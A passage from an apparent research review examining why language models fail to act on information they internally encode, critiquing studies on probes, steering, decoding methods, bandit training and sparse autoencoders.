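Here b(a′) is the decoded probability that the opponent plays a′, and u(a, a′) is the payoff from playing a against a′. Suppose A yields 8 if the opponent plays A and 2 if it plays B, while B yields 5 and 4 in the same two cases. If the opponent plays A 70% of the time, the expected payoff is 6.2 for A and 4.7 for B. If it plays A 20% of the time, the expected payoffs are 3.2 and 4.2, so the best response changes from A to B.

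This best response beat the model's own play in about 95% of games, but that figure makes the advantage look larger than it is. The researchers scored the model's full set of action probabilities, so a model that gives the worse action even a 1% chance loses slightly. They report the same conclusion when they score only the model's most likely action. The size of the loss is more informative than how often it occurs. Llama captured 34.4% of the possible gain over random play, which is equivalent to choosing the better action about 67% of the time if games with more at stake count for more. Acting on the decoded estimate would have achieved 96.2% of the improvement still available.

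Some of that loss can't come from ignoring the opponent. The researchers drew the payoffs at random from the same range, so in about half of the games one action is better whatever the opponent does. A model that chooses badly in those games has failed to compare the payoffs. Measuring the loss separately for the two kinds of game would show how much of it depends on the model's belief about the opponent.

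One objection is that the probe may read one representation of the opponent while a different one determines the action. Sobotka and colleagues also steered the models along the probe's direction, which moved their play towards the intended target in only about 70% of these games, compared with 50% by chance. If the objection is right, the effect may be weak only because they steered the wrong representation.

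They reply that the payoff comparison involves no steering. An accurate estimate was available at the final token, whatever governs the action, and the model earned less than it could have by using that estimate. The same gap appeared with beliefs the models stated in words, which require no probe. They also argue that every later component can access anything a linear probe can read, because each starts by taking weighted sums of the residual stream. If the representation behind the action omits this estimate, they count the omission as one way of failing to turn the belief into action.

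The reply supports the claim that useful information went unused, but it doesn't show that the model formed its own estimate and then ignored it. A linear predictor trained on the raw record of play estimated the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe, since the estimate is little more than a count of past moves. The payoff gap would probably be similar if the researchers replaced the probe with that count. A later component can also have access to the information without having learned to extract it, whereas the probe learned its direction from 2,600 labelled games.

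Part of the failure also occurs when the model chooses its answer. When A was the best response, Llama often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when B was best, B's probability was much lower on average and varied widely. Llama favored the letter A even when the prompt listed B first. Fitting a threshold to the A−B margin, as in the YES/NO study, would show how much of the payoff gap this preference explains.

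To isolate the step between belief and choice, researchers could probe for the expected advantage of A over B:

D = Σ_a′ b(a′) [u(A, a′) − u(B, a′)]

In the example with a 70% opponent, D is 1.5. If a probe can recover the belief and the payoffs but not D, the model probably hasn't combined them, at least in a simple form. If the probe can recover D but the logit margin doesn't follow D, the problem is in a later step. Researchers could train an SAE on these games and look for separate latents for the opponent's habits, the better action and the letter A. Changing each latent in turn would show whether the model responds weakly to the belief because it hasn't combined the belief with the payoffs or because its preference for the letter is stronger.

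A model may also play well without the belief that researchers are looking for. In another version of the game, the prompt described two possible types of opponent only by their payoffs. Llama chose the best response 94% of the time, although the opponent's type was harder to decode in this version than in the others. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that Llama may have acted directly on the payoffs and the record of play.

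Newer models lose less at this stage. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini would have gained from following its own stated beliefs in only 8.5% of two-action games, but in 28.1% of three-action games. The researchers couldn't access the model's activations, so they can't tell whether its hidden estimates were better than its stated ones.

### Agents that reason before they act

An agent that writes out its reasoning has more opportunities to turn a belief into an action and to revise either one. Okcu and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b through the text maze 200 times, totaling 3,194 moves. They used linear probes to decode whether the agent had the key and whether the door was open, and a small neural network to decode its position. Since the maze has no payoff table, they estimated how much the agent valued each state from its moves.

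The belief–action gap R is the expected value of the best move under the decoded belief minus the expected value of the move the agent chose. In a constructed example, moving up is worth 3.95 and moving right is worth 2.47, so an agent that moves right has a gap of 1.48.

Okcu and colleagues measured the gap between the agent's beliefs and its moves twice, first by forcing it to move immediately and then after it had reasoned. Reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268, but the position probe's accuracy on new states fell from 34.8% to 13.1%. They conclude that reasoning made the agent's moves more consistent with its beliefs without making the beliefs more precise.

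The drop in R may partly come from the method. The agent's values were fitted separately before and after reasoning. The earlier values predicted only 29% of its moves in new states, compared with 45% for the later ones and 25% for guessing among the four moves. Moves look inconsistent with estimated values that predict them badly, so a better fit lowers R by itself. A vaguer belief can also lower R, because averaging over many possible positions makes the four moves look more alike.

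Tracking the agent's preferred move during its reasoning gives clearer evidence. At successive points, the researchers forced a choice, recorded which move the agent favoured, and asked it six simple questions about nearby walls, the key and the door. Across these decisions, the favoured move changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes coincided with any answer becoming correct or incorrect. In 66 of the 161 changes from an optimal move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct. So the agent could switch to a worse move without becoming wrong about its surroundings. It could still have been wrong about the route, since none of the six questions covered which way led to the goal.

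Researchers would need to know whether the activations show which move is best to distinguish bad planning from a failure after planning. In a control in another maze, Okcu and colleagues trained the value model on a planner's optimal moves, and it predicted those moves 96% of the time, compared with 45% when they trained it on the agent's own moves. This suggests that the activations contain enough information to choose well, but the value model may have learned some of the planning from the planner's moves. The agent's moves are also harder to predict because it samples them at random from its probabilities.

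Changing the written reasoning had a much larger effect on the agent than changing its activations. When the researchers added one sentence calling the agent's second choice correct, the agent switched to that move in every case where it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed its preference 9.6% of the time. Steering the activations of about the last 12 reasoning tokens produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases, no better than a random direction of the same size. Copying the entire state of those tokens from another decision raised this to 20.8%.

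Redundant copies of the chosen move could explain why these edits had a weak effect. The agent had usually settled on its move about halfway through its reasoning, and attention still had access to everything before the last few tokens. An SAE could find latents for each move and show where else they are active. Changing the same latent at every token where it is active would be a much stronger test.

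### On the way to the final token

Researchers can test whether information travels from one token to another by blocking attention between them. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) blocked attention from one input digit to the answer in a transformer that solves arithmetic problems. Blocking it in only the first layer left accuracy at 99.8%, while blocking it in every layer cut accuracy to 32%. A probe could read quantities resembling a quotient at that digit, most clearly around the third layer. But the answer depended most on what attention carried from the digit in early layers, and this dependence didn't match the probe's results across layers. The digit's activations mattered, but the probe couldn't identify which information in them the answer depended on.

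Blocking attention from the elements' names would similarly test whether the model represents empowerment too late to use it in the alchemy game. Sobotka and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that Llama 3.1 70B generally represents such quantities too late. In their games, the opponent's type became readable at the final token around layer 30, shortly before a probe became better at predicting the action, in layers 35 to 40. The type remained readable in later layers, so the model had not erased it before answering.

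Empowerment may behave differently, since the model has to estimate it for many elements at once. With SAEs trained on activations at both the elements' tokens and the final token, researchers could trace empowerment through the layers. If a latent for the empowerment of "human" appears in an early layer at the word itself and nothing related appears at the final token in any layer, attention is probably failing to carry the information forward. If the latent appears at the word only in layers after the choice is already settled at the final token, the model is deciding too early.

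## Attempts to make a model act on what it encodes

If a model encodes a useful quantity but makes little use of it, strengthening that quantity in the model's activations should improve its choices. Pan and colleagues tried this in the alchemy game, and no setting helped. Other researchers have tried it on other tasks, or have used different decoding, longer reasoning or further training instead of editing the activations.

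An improvement supports the diagnosis only if it depends on what the model encodes about each case. Suppose a model reads patients' messages and encodes danger as a number q, which is 3 for urgent messages and −3 for harmless ones. It recommends urgent care when 0.2q − 1 is above zero. It never does so, because the result is −0.4 for urgent messages and −1.6 for harmless ones. Doubling q changes these results to 0.2 and −2.2, which makes both decisions correct. Adding 4 to every q also works (0.4 and −0.8), because the model's encoding still separates the two kinds of message. But adding 10 gives 1.6 and 0.4, so the model recommends urgent care for everyone, regardless of what it encodes about the patient. This corrects every miss, so researchers need to count false alarms as well.

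A failed edit is at least as hard to interpret as an ablation that changes nothing. The probe may have learned a distinction from its labels that the model never makes, or the model may already have given the right answer in words that the researchers' scoring didn't count as correct.

### Missed medical hazards

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, asked two language models to assess 400 patient cases. Physicians had labelled 144 of these as hazards, such as drug interactions or allergic reactions, and 256 as benign. The models answered in free text, and a program counted an answer as a detection if it contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 hazards (45%) and raised false alarms on 40 benign cases. Steerling-8B, which passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts, detected 51 hazards (35%)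 and raised 78 false alarms.

A linear probe on Qwen's activations separated hazards from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The researchers then tried four ways of correcting the missed hazards. In Steerling, they overwrote the values of 20 concepts associated with the type of hazard. In Qwen, they clamped 20 SAE latents at layer 14 to their average values on detected hazards, or to twice those values. They also shifted Qwen's activations along the direction from their average on missed hazards to their average on detected ones, at layer 22 and, in a separate experiment, at layer 23. The study counts the edits at layers 22 and 23 as two methods, although they are almost the same.

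| Edit | Misses corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, hazard latents clamped | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, random latents clamped | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 22 direction at strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 23 direction at strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
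| Qwen, random direction at strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction at strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 23 direction at strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

(The Steerling rows cover only the 132 hazards that a physician wrote for the study.)

In Steerling, editing random concepts worked no worse than editing the relevant ones. After the random edit, the model detected 31% of the hazards it had originally missed and 38% of those it had originally detected, so its original answer hardly predicted its new one. The researchers had sampled the original answers at temperature 1, so running the model again without any edit would probably have changed many of them.

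The direction at layer 23 did better. At strength 10 it corrected 24% of the misses and raised detection from 45% to 56%. At strength 5 it clearly beat a random direction, but the researchers ran out of computing time before running that control at strength 10. They also derived the direction from the same 144 hazards they tested it on. A difference between two averages will partly separate the cases it came from even if the labels are random. Each activation has 3,584 numbers, and in this sample chance alone would produce the separation they report (0.97 standard deviations) if the activations varied about equally in just 34 directions.

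More seriously, the study reports how steering affected the hazards but not the 256 benign cases. The steering direction has a cosine similarity of 0.50 with the direction that separates hazards from benign cases, so steering could easily make benign messages look more dangerous too. Without the false-alarm rate, we can't tell whether Qwen made better use of what it encodes or just became more cautious in every case.

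### How large the gap was

Basu and colleagues describe a gap of 53 percentage points between what Qwen encodes and what it does. They subtract Qwen's detection rate, 45.1%, from the probe's AUROC, 98.2%, but these are different measures. On accuracy, the probe scores 96% and Qwen's answers score 70%, a gap of 26 points.

Some of the remaining gap comes from the scoring. Qwen often wrote advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which didn't match any phrase on the list. A better parser raised detection from 45% to 73%, adding 40 detections from the same answers, while the best steering edit corrected 19 misses. Basu and colleagues argue that the parser affects steered and unsteered answers equally and so doesn't bias the comparison. But they also used it to decide which cases counted as missed when they built the steering direction. If about half of the 79 "misses" were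 detections worded differently, the direction may partly reflect a difference in how advice is worded, and some of the 19 corrections may be changes of wording.

The labels also add to the gap. Of the 132 hazards written for the study, 37 concern privacy or patients' adherence to their prescriptions. The prompt asked Qwen about clinical hazards, and the parser counted only advice to seek emergency or prompt care. A probe trained on the physicians' labels can learn what the physicians count as a hazard, but Qwen received only the prompt.

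It is unclear whether the probe detected hazards or only the source of each case. The other 200 cases were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme, and only 12 of these were hazards. Knowing only which half a case comes from gives an AUROC of about 0.83. Calling every written case a hazard and every real message benign would be right 80% of the time, which is more accurate than Qwen.

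The source can't explain the whole result, though. Even if the probe ranked every hazard above every benign case from the other half and made no mistakes among the real messages, it would still have to rank about 93% of the pairs within the written half correctly to reach an overall AUROC of 0.982. So it picks up something about the hazards themselves. Much of this may be vocabulary, because the AUROC was already 0.96 at the first layer measured. The researchers averaged the activations over all the input tokens, and at that early layer the average is little more than a record of which words occur. A classifier trained on word counts would show how much of the probe's success depends on Qwen's computation.

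### Why the SAE edit changed nothing

The SAE result seems to show that the model encodes information about hazards that doesn't influence its decisions. Basu and colleagues found 3,695 latents associated with hazards, yet clamping the top 20 didn't turn any misses into detections or any detections into misses. They suggest that later layers compensated for the edit. This is possible, given the redundancy and repair that other studies have found, but they didn't test it by comparing later activations with and without the edit.

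A simpler explanation is that the 20 clamped latents may carry very little of the signal. On average, 1,455 of the SAE's 16,384 latents were active on each token, so each activation was still spread across many latents. The target values were also a poor choice. The researchers picked latents that differ between hazards and benign cases, then set them to their average on detected hazards. Missed hazards are also hazards, so their latents may have been close to that average already. For example, if a latent averages 1.0 on detected hazards and 0.9 on missed ones, clamping it adds only 0.1. Doubling the target makes a larger change, but still only to 20 latents.

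Getting exactly zero changes is also a little suspicious, because the edit replaced the activation with the SAE's output, and reconstruction errors alone usually affect what a model writes. The random latents changed nothing either. A bug that kept the edit from reaching the model would produce the same result. Forcing a latent with an obvious effect, such as one that switches the answer to French, would have shown whether edits at layer 14 affected the output.

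Basu and colleagues also propose using the probe as a separate monitor that flags cases for a human, without changing the model. *MIRROR* (2026) gives some support for intervening outside the model. In subject areas where models were weak, even those with above-chance knowledge of their own weaknesses failed to act on it in 56% of cases, and showing them that knowledge in the prompt wasn't enough. Routing tasks by scores measured in advance cut failures by 76%. That may be the practical solution for many systems, but it relies on test scores and an outside rule, so the model still isn't using anything it encodes.

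### Sampling from earlier layers

Another approach changes how the model picks its next token. Tan, Parascandolo and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training*, studied reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earned a reward. In earlier models, a higher temperature made it more likely that at least one of several attempts would succeed, but in the newer ones it often didn't help. The final layer of Qwen3-4B-Thinking typically gives over 90% of the probability to a single token, so raising the temperature has little effect. Applying the output matrix to the middle layers gave probabilities that were much more spread out.

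Their method, Latent Exploration Decoding (LED), takes the final layer's k most likely tokens and adds up the probabilities that these tokens receive from layer l to the last layer, L:

p_l(j) = Σᵢ pᵢ(j) / Σⱼ′ Σᵢ pᵢ(j′), with i running from l to L

LED sums token probabilities across layers, tries several starting layers, and samples from the resulting distribution with the highest entropy (the most evenly spread one). Suppose the final layer gives "actually" 0.9 and "wait" 0.1, and the layer below gives them 0.3 and 0.4, with the rest on other tokens. The sums are 1.2 and 0.5, so the chance of "wait" rises from 10% to 29%. LED does this only during the written reasoning, and mainly when the final layer is unsure.

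On one competition problem, the outcome depended on whether the model wrote "actually" or "wait". With ordinary decoding, it wrote "actually" and kept listing cases until it reached its length limit. With LED, it wrote "wait", re-examined the problem and found a short solution.

LED's average gains across the models and benchmarks were small, at 0.61 percentage points for accuracy on a single attempt and 1.03 points for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. For MiMo-7B-RL, one of the three main models, the whole gain over 16 attempts came from solving one more competition problem. LED also helped when used to generate attempts during reinforcement learning. With ordinary decoding, the resulting model scored 43.1%, compared with 42.0% for a model trained the usual way. It scored 45.4% when it also used LED in the test.

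LED requires no extra training and reuses activations the model has already computed, so it picks tokens using existing information. The reasoning that follows "wait", by contrast, is new computation. However, the spread in the middle layers may not represent uncertainty about the problem, because those layers may not have finished processing. One could test this by flattening the final layer's probabilities by the same amount at the same tokens. If LED did better than this, the middle layers would be contributing more than randomness.

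In the models Tan and colleagues examined, the next token was not settled until the last few layers. This is hard to reconcile with Pan and colleagues' idea that Llama decides in its first layers, although applying the output matrix to early layers is a crude way to read them.

### Reasoning before the choice

Longer reasoning often helps a model choose well, and the maze experiments by Okcu and colleagues suggest that it does more than give the model time to use what it already encoded. When they forced the agent to choose at points during its reasoning, the move it eventually made had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning, not far above chance (0.25), and 0.92 in the last quarter. The rise was almost the same when they looked only at points before the agent had first proposed a move in its reasoning. If the agent had settled its choice in advance and only needed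 to express it, the probability would have been high from the start.

Okcu and colleagues also took the reasoning from one decision and placed it after the prompt for another. The agent then gave the move from the transplanted reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and its original move for the current prompt only 0.13 to 0.17. So the written reasoning largely determined the move, even when it described a different situation. In this maze, the agent seems to choose a move while reasoning and then follow that choice, probably using information about walls and positions that it already had.

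*From Knowing to Acting* (2026) interprets reasoning differently. It compares how well models judge that they need a tool with whether they call one, using

gap = P(right judgement, wrong action) − P(wrong judgement, right action)

For Qwen3-235B, the gap was 42.6 percentage points in the ordinary version and 2.0 in the version trained to reason first. The paper concludes that thinking mainly turns judgements that are already correct into tool calls. If so, the model is using information it already had, but the gap can shrink for other reasons. The gap is the difference between the rates of two kinds of mismatch, so rates of 22% and 20% would also give a gap of 2 points. Every task in this part of the benchmark also required a tool, so a model could close the gap by calling tools more often, without using its judgement. A fair test would include tasks that don't need a tool and check whether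 the extra calls occur on the tasks that do.

### Training on the decision task

The clearest behavioural example of a model failing to act on uncertainty comes from bandit tasks. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 27B to write out the UCB calculation for a set of buttons and press the one with the highest value. The model's calculation identified the right button 87% of the time. After a correct calculation, however, the model pressed that button 21% of the time and the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time.

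By the study's definitions, with each of those greedy presses the model passed over a button it had never tried, which UCB treats as infinitely uncertain. This information was in the model's own text, so finding it didn't require a probe. When the researchers made the model try every button once at the start, it came close to UCB's performance. It could evidently use payoffs once it had them, but gave too little weight to untried buttons.

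They then trained the smaller 2B and 9B models by reinforcement learning on their own written reasoning. With ten buttons, the share of buttons that the 2B model tried rose by 12 percentage points. Adding a one-point bonus during training each time the model tried a new button raised the share further, from 50% to 70%. Training also weakened the 2B model's competing habit of copying the most frequent earlier action. When the prompt contained few repetitions, the rate of copying fell from 70% to 35%. Training of this kind can make a quantity influence a model's decisions more, even if the model encodes it no better than before.

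Schmied and colleagues say that training narrows the gap between knowing and doing, but they measured that gap only in the untrained 27B model. *PaperGuide* (2026) measured it in a trained model, a 7B agent for reading scientific papers, on a three-option version of the task. When its calculation was correct, the agent chose the correct action 50.3% of the time, compared with 41.6% for the untrained model. This is modest evidence that training helped the agent act on its calculations. But correct calculations were rare in both models, at 16.5% and 13.7% of steps. Picking one of three options at random would be right 33% of the time, so the models' main problem was the calculation.

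A model can also get better results by relying less on uncertainty. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen 2.5 models on bandit tasks whose prompts listed each arm's average reward and number of pulls. These results are for the 7B model with five arms. A suffix failure means the player never chose the best arm again after step 50 of 300.

| Player | Best arm chosen | Arm with highest average so far chosen | Suffix failures |
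|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63% | 65% | 0% |
| Rewarded for matching UCB's choices | 86% | 97% | 7.8% |
| UCB itself | 81% | 95% | 3.1% |

The trained model beat its teacher on average but was more likely to abandon the best arm for good. (With 64 games, 7.8% is five failures and 3.1% is two, so the difference between model and teacher is uncertain.) The model's written reasoning points to a cause. UCB adds this bonus to an arm's average reward, where t is the number of steps so far and N is the number of times the player has pulled the arm:

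C √(log t / N)

In 98% of its reasoning, the trained model instead wrote

C √(log(N + 1) / N)

For an arm with four pulls and C set to 0.5, UCB's bonus grows from 0.43 at step 20 to 0.60 at step 300, so UCB eventually tries the arm again. The model's bonus stays at 0.32 until the model pulls the arm again, which may never happen. The model didn't follow its own formula exactly, since it made arithmetic errors and often chose the arm with the highest average. But in this case training taught it a new calculation that gives uncertainty less weight, so the higher scores aren't evidence that it began to use an uncertainty signal it had been ignoring.

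The two studies appear to disagree about whether reinforcement learning makes models explore more, but this may be because their models started out behaving differently. Before reinforcement learning, Gemma 2B stuck to about four of ten buttons, so it could earn more by trying others. The Qwen model chose the arm with the best average only about half the time in the first 50 steps, and choosing it more often would have raised its reward. Reinforcement learning favours whatever behaviour earns more, and with a fixed horizon of 50 steps there is little to gain from rechecking an arm that has done badly.

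Both studies measured only behaviour, so neither shows whether training changed what the models encode or how they use it. The probes and swaps suggested earlier for comparing two Llama models could settle this if researchers ran them before and after training.

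## Whether sparse autoencoders do better than simpler methods

Most of the studies that traced where models lose information used linear probes instead of SAEs, and some of the clearest results came from the model's output scores alone. SAEs take longer to train than probes, and their results depend on extra settings such as the sparsity weight, so researchers need a good reason to use them.

One reason to use an SAE rather than a probe is that an SAE learns its latents without labels for the target quantity. A probe is trained on those labels, so it will use anything that helps predict the quantity. Researchers can also change latents one at a time, while a probe gives a single direction that may mix several features. And because they can look up which texts activate each latent, they can split a probe's direction into latents to find out what information the probe uses.

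The first advantage shrinks when researchers pick whichever of 8,192 latents best tracks empowerment, because this also uses the labels, only after the autoencoder is trained. Researchers also don't always need separate units to test whether a model uses a quantity. In the study of truth in Gemma 2 9B, removing the probe's whole direction flipped about as many answers as removing the best 16 latents.

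### SAEs with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary SAEs with versions that have one part fixed at random values, to measure how much training improves an SAE's latents.

- **Frozen decoder:** each latent has a random direction, but the encoder still learns when the latent should be active.
- **Frozen encoder:** each latent responds to a random pattern in the activation. Training adjusts only its threshold and its direction in the decoder.
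- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction starts at random and can move, but its cosine similarity with the starting direction has to stay at 0.8 or above.

These are the results for one type of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three training runs:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
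| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The probing test picks the latent whose activation differs most between two kinds of text, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures how accurately it separates them (guessing would score 0.5). The editing test changes latents to make the model say, for example, that Paris is in Japan while still saying that people in Paris speak French. Its score averages the success rates for changing the target fact and for leaving other facts unchanged.

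The editing results are weaker evidence against SAEs than they appear. An edit that does nothing should score about 0.5, because it leaves every other fact unchanged. One frozen SAE for Llama 3 8B explained none of the variance and performed at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. The frozen decoder's 0.554 is therefore only slightly better than no edit.

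Only the soft-frozen decoder matches the trained SAE, and it can still learn a fair amount. A direction that starts out unrelated to a feature can turn far enough to reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with it. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen direction has almost no chance of starting with a similarity of at least 0.8 to any given feature, but a latent with a similarity of 0.6 could still be useful for editing.

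The probing results matter more for finding a latent that tracks empowerment, because that search relies on the values the encoder produces. The frozen encoder is therefore the closest comparison, and it achieved 62% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. Trained SAEs were still significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons across all the models and layers. But a latent can separate two kinds of text fairly well even if it responds to a randomly chosen pattern.

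### What this means for one correlated latent

Suppose a model encodes empowerment perfectly along one direction, and its activations vary about equally in 42 directions. If researchers draw 8,192 directions at random, the best one will correlate with empowerment at about 0.55, which is the figure Pan and colleagues report for their best latent in Llama 3.1 70B. (With 200 directions of equal variance, it would be about 0.27.)

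Unlike the chance correlations discussed earlier, this correlation is real, because the random direction partly overlaps with the one that encodes empowerment. It would pass a shuffle test and hold up on new games. It would be good evidence that the model encodes empowerment, but it wouldn't show that the SAE had isolated a unit for it. As with the prediction-error latent in Demircan and colleagues' study, most of what an ablation removed would be unrelated to the quantity.

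Researchers can check for this by repeating the search with a frozen-encoder SAE and ablating its best latent. If this random latent tracks empowerment as closely as the trained one, and ablating it changes the model's choices as much, these tests give no reason to prefer the trained latent. Each SAE in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments took about 12 hours to train on one A100, a data-centre GPU. An SAE trained only on activations from a game would usually take less time.

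An SAE can explain most of the variance in a model's activations and still miss most of the features. Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. Four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the features they recovered were common. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while another type recovered three of the 3,200.

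### Reading a known quantity

If the aim is only to detect a quantity, linear probes usually do better than sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared SAE probes with five standard methods, including logistic regression, on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks using activations from Gemma 2 9B. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes, while the standard methods used the raw activations.

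Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a researcher who tries every available method and keeps the one that does best on validation data. Adding SAE probes to the choices changed the researcher's pick on 14 of the 113 tasks and made the average result slightly worse. They then tried conditions in which they expected SAEs to help, such as very few examples, unbalanced classes and wrong labels. SAEs gave no overall advantage in any of them.

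One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. The latent responded to the English words more than to the concept. An alchemy latent that tracks "human" could have the same fault, which would be easy to test by translating the element names.

Anthropic researchers had earlier found a small advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest value across all the tokens in a text. Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced this. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets, and taking the highest value across tokens raised this to 19.6%. But when the researchers also gave the baseline a good way to combine tokens, the figure fell to 8.7%. (These percentages would fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so the exact rates are uncertain.) *Takeaways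 from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising SAE results repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong baseline.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in March 2025. They trained probes to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including those disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They tested the probes on new datasets and on types of jailbreak that the training data didn't include. A linear probe scored an AUROC of 0.999. Single latents did much worse. Small groups of latents did nearly as well as the linear probe on prompts like those in the training data, but fell behind on the new ones.

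Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Part of the remaining loss came from the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. A linear probe trained on the reconstruction instead of the original activation lost 0.001 to 0.002 on familiar data, but 0.04 to 0.05 on the new prompts. An SAE can therefore appear to keep a quantity in one version of a task and lose some of it in another. As a result, the team reduced its work on SAEs but kept them as one tool among several.

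### Latents that change between training runs

A linear probe trained twice on the same data gives nearly the same direction each time, because logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution. SAE training has many good solutions, and its random starting point affects which one it finds.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched it to the same latent in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of latents were shared for an SAE with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, and 42% for a smaller SAE on Pythia 160M. Even when they trained nine of the smaller SAEs, about 35% of the latents in one appeared in none of the others.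 Many of these unmatched latents had clear interpretations, so a latent can be easy to interpret without being reproducible.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they had a close match in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, with a close match in at most 5%. To compare the two groups' effects on the model's predictions, they removed four unstable latents for every stable one, since unstable latents are active less often. Removing the unstable ones still had a much smaller effect.

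This result is also a reply to Korznikov and colleagues. GPT-2's activation vectors have 768 numbers, and two random directions in 768 dimensions almost never have a cosine similarity of 0.7, so latents that return in nearly every run must reflect something in the data or the model. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of this stability disappeared, although many of the latents still scored as interpretable on an automatic test. Checking whether a latent reappears is therefore a useful way to screen out random latents.

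Unstable latents may still carry real information. Gerasimov and colleagues found that these latents change from run to run but together occupy much the same part of the activation space. Suppose a plane in that space represents two independent quantities with equal variance, empowerment (x) and word frequency (y). One SAE might have latents for x and y, and another might have latents for x + y and x − y. The best latent's correlation with empowerment is 1 in the first SAE and 0.71 in the second, but a linear probe on both latents recovers empowerment perfectly in either SAE.

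This is another reason to doubt that the layer-72 peak for empowerment would reappear with a new set of SAEs. Pan and colleagues used SAEs with ReLU and a sparsity penalty, which are more stable than TopK SAEs. But when Gerasimov and colleagues compared two SAEs of this type, 81% of latents were stable in the sparser one and 76% in the one with more active latents. Pan and colleagues used a very small sparsity weight, which allows more latents to be active.

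### Discovery and detection

Defenders of SAEs reply that these comparisons test them on the wrong task. An SAE can reveal a feature that nobody thought to label, which a probe can't do because it needs a label for what it looks for. Smith and colleagues found this useful themselves. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so they corrected the data before training their probes. The linear probe's near-perfect score therefore partly depended on an SAE.

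Kantamneni and colleagues had similar successes. A latent that seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences often didn't match the labels in a well-known grammar dataset, and many of those labels turned out to be wrong. Using another latent, they found that AI-written texts in a different dataset tended to end with a full stop, while human ones tended to end with a space. However, they could also find both problems without an SAE, by examining the sentences or tokens to which an ordinary probe responded most strongly. The SAE's remaining advantage was that it provided several separate clues at once, and tools for interpreting them were already available.

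Asking whether a model encodes empowerment is mostly a detection problem, because the researcher already has its value for every option. This gives the probe everything it needs, and if the probe fails, an SAE is unlikely to succeed, since each latent's score is itself a weighted sum of the same numbers. (A group of latents could occasionally succeed where a linear probe fails, because ReLU makes latents nonlinear.)

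SAEs are suited to the parts of the test where the researcher doesn't know what to look for. If the model doesn't use empowerment in its choices, latents with a large effect on the logit margin could suggest what it uses instead. SAEs can also help explain a successful probe. For example, looking at which elements activate Pan and colleagues' layer-2 "uncertainty" latent would help show whether the latent only tracks list position.

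### Raw neurons

Researchers can also skip the SAE and look for the quantity in the individual numbers of an activation. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, did this for a model's "value", meaning its chance of solving a problem. They trained a small neural network to predict whether the model would answer correctly, using the individual numbers in the residual stream, or "neurons", as inputs. They then kept only the inputs with the largest weights and found that fewer than 1% of the neurons predicted success about as well as the full set.

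They also tested whether the model needs these neurons. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for reasoning, they set the top 1% (about 36 of 3,584 numbers) to zero in one layer at a time:

| What the researchers set to zero | Accuracy on maths problems, average over four layers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.2% |
| Value neurons | 20.3% |
| Random neurons | 74.6% |
| Neurons chosen by a probe for the next token | 76.4% |
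| Neurons chosen by a standard pruning method | 65.8% |

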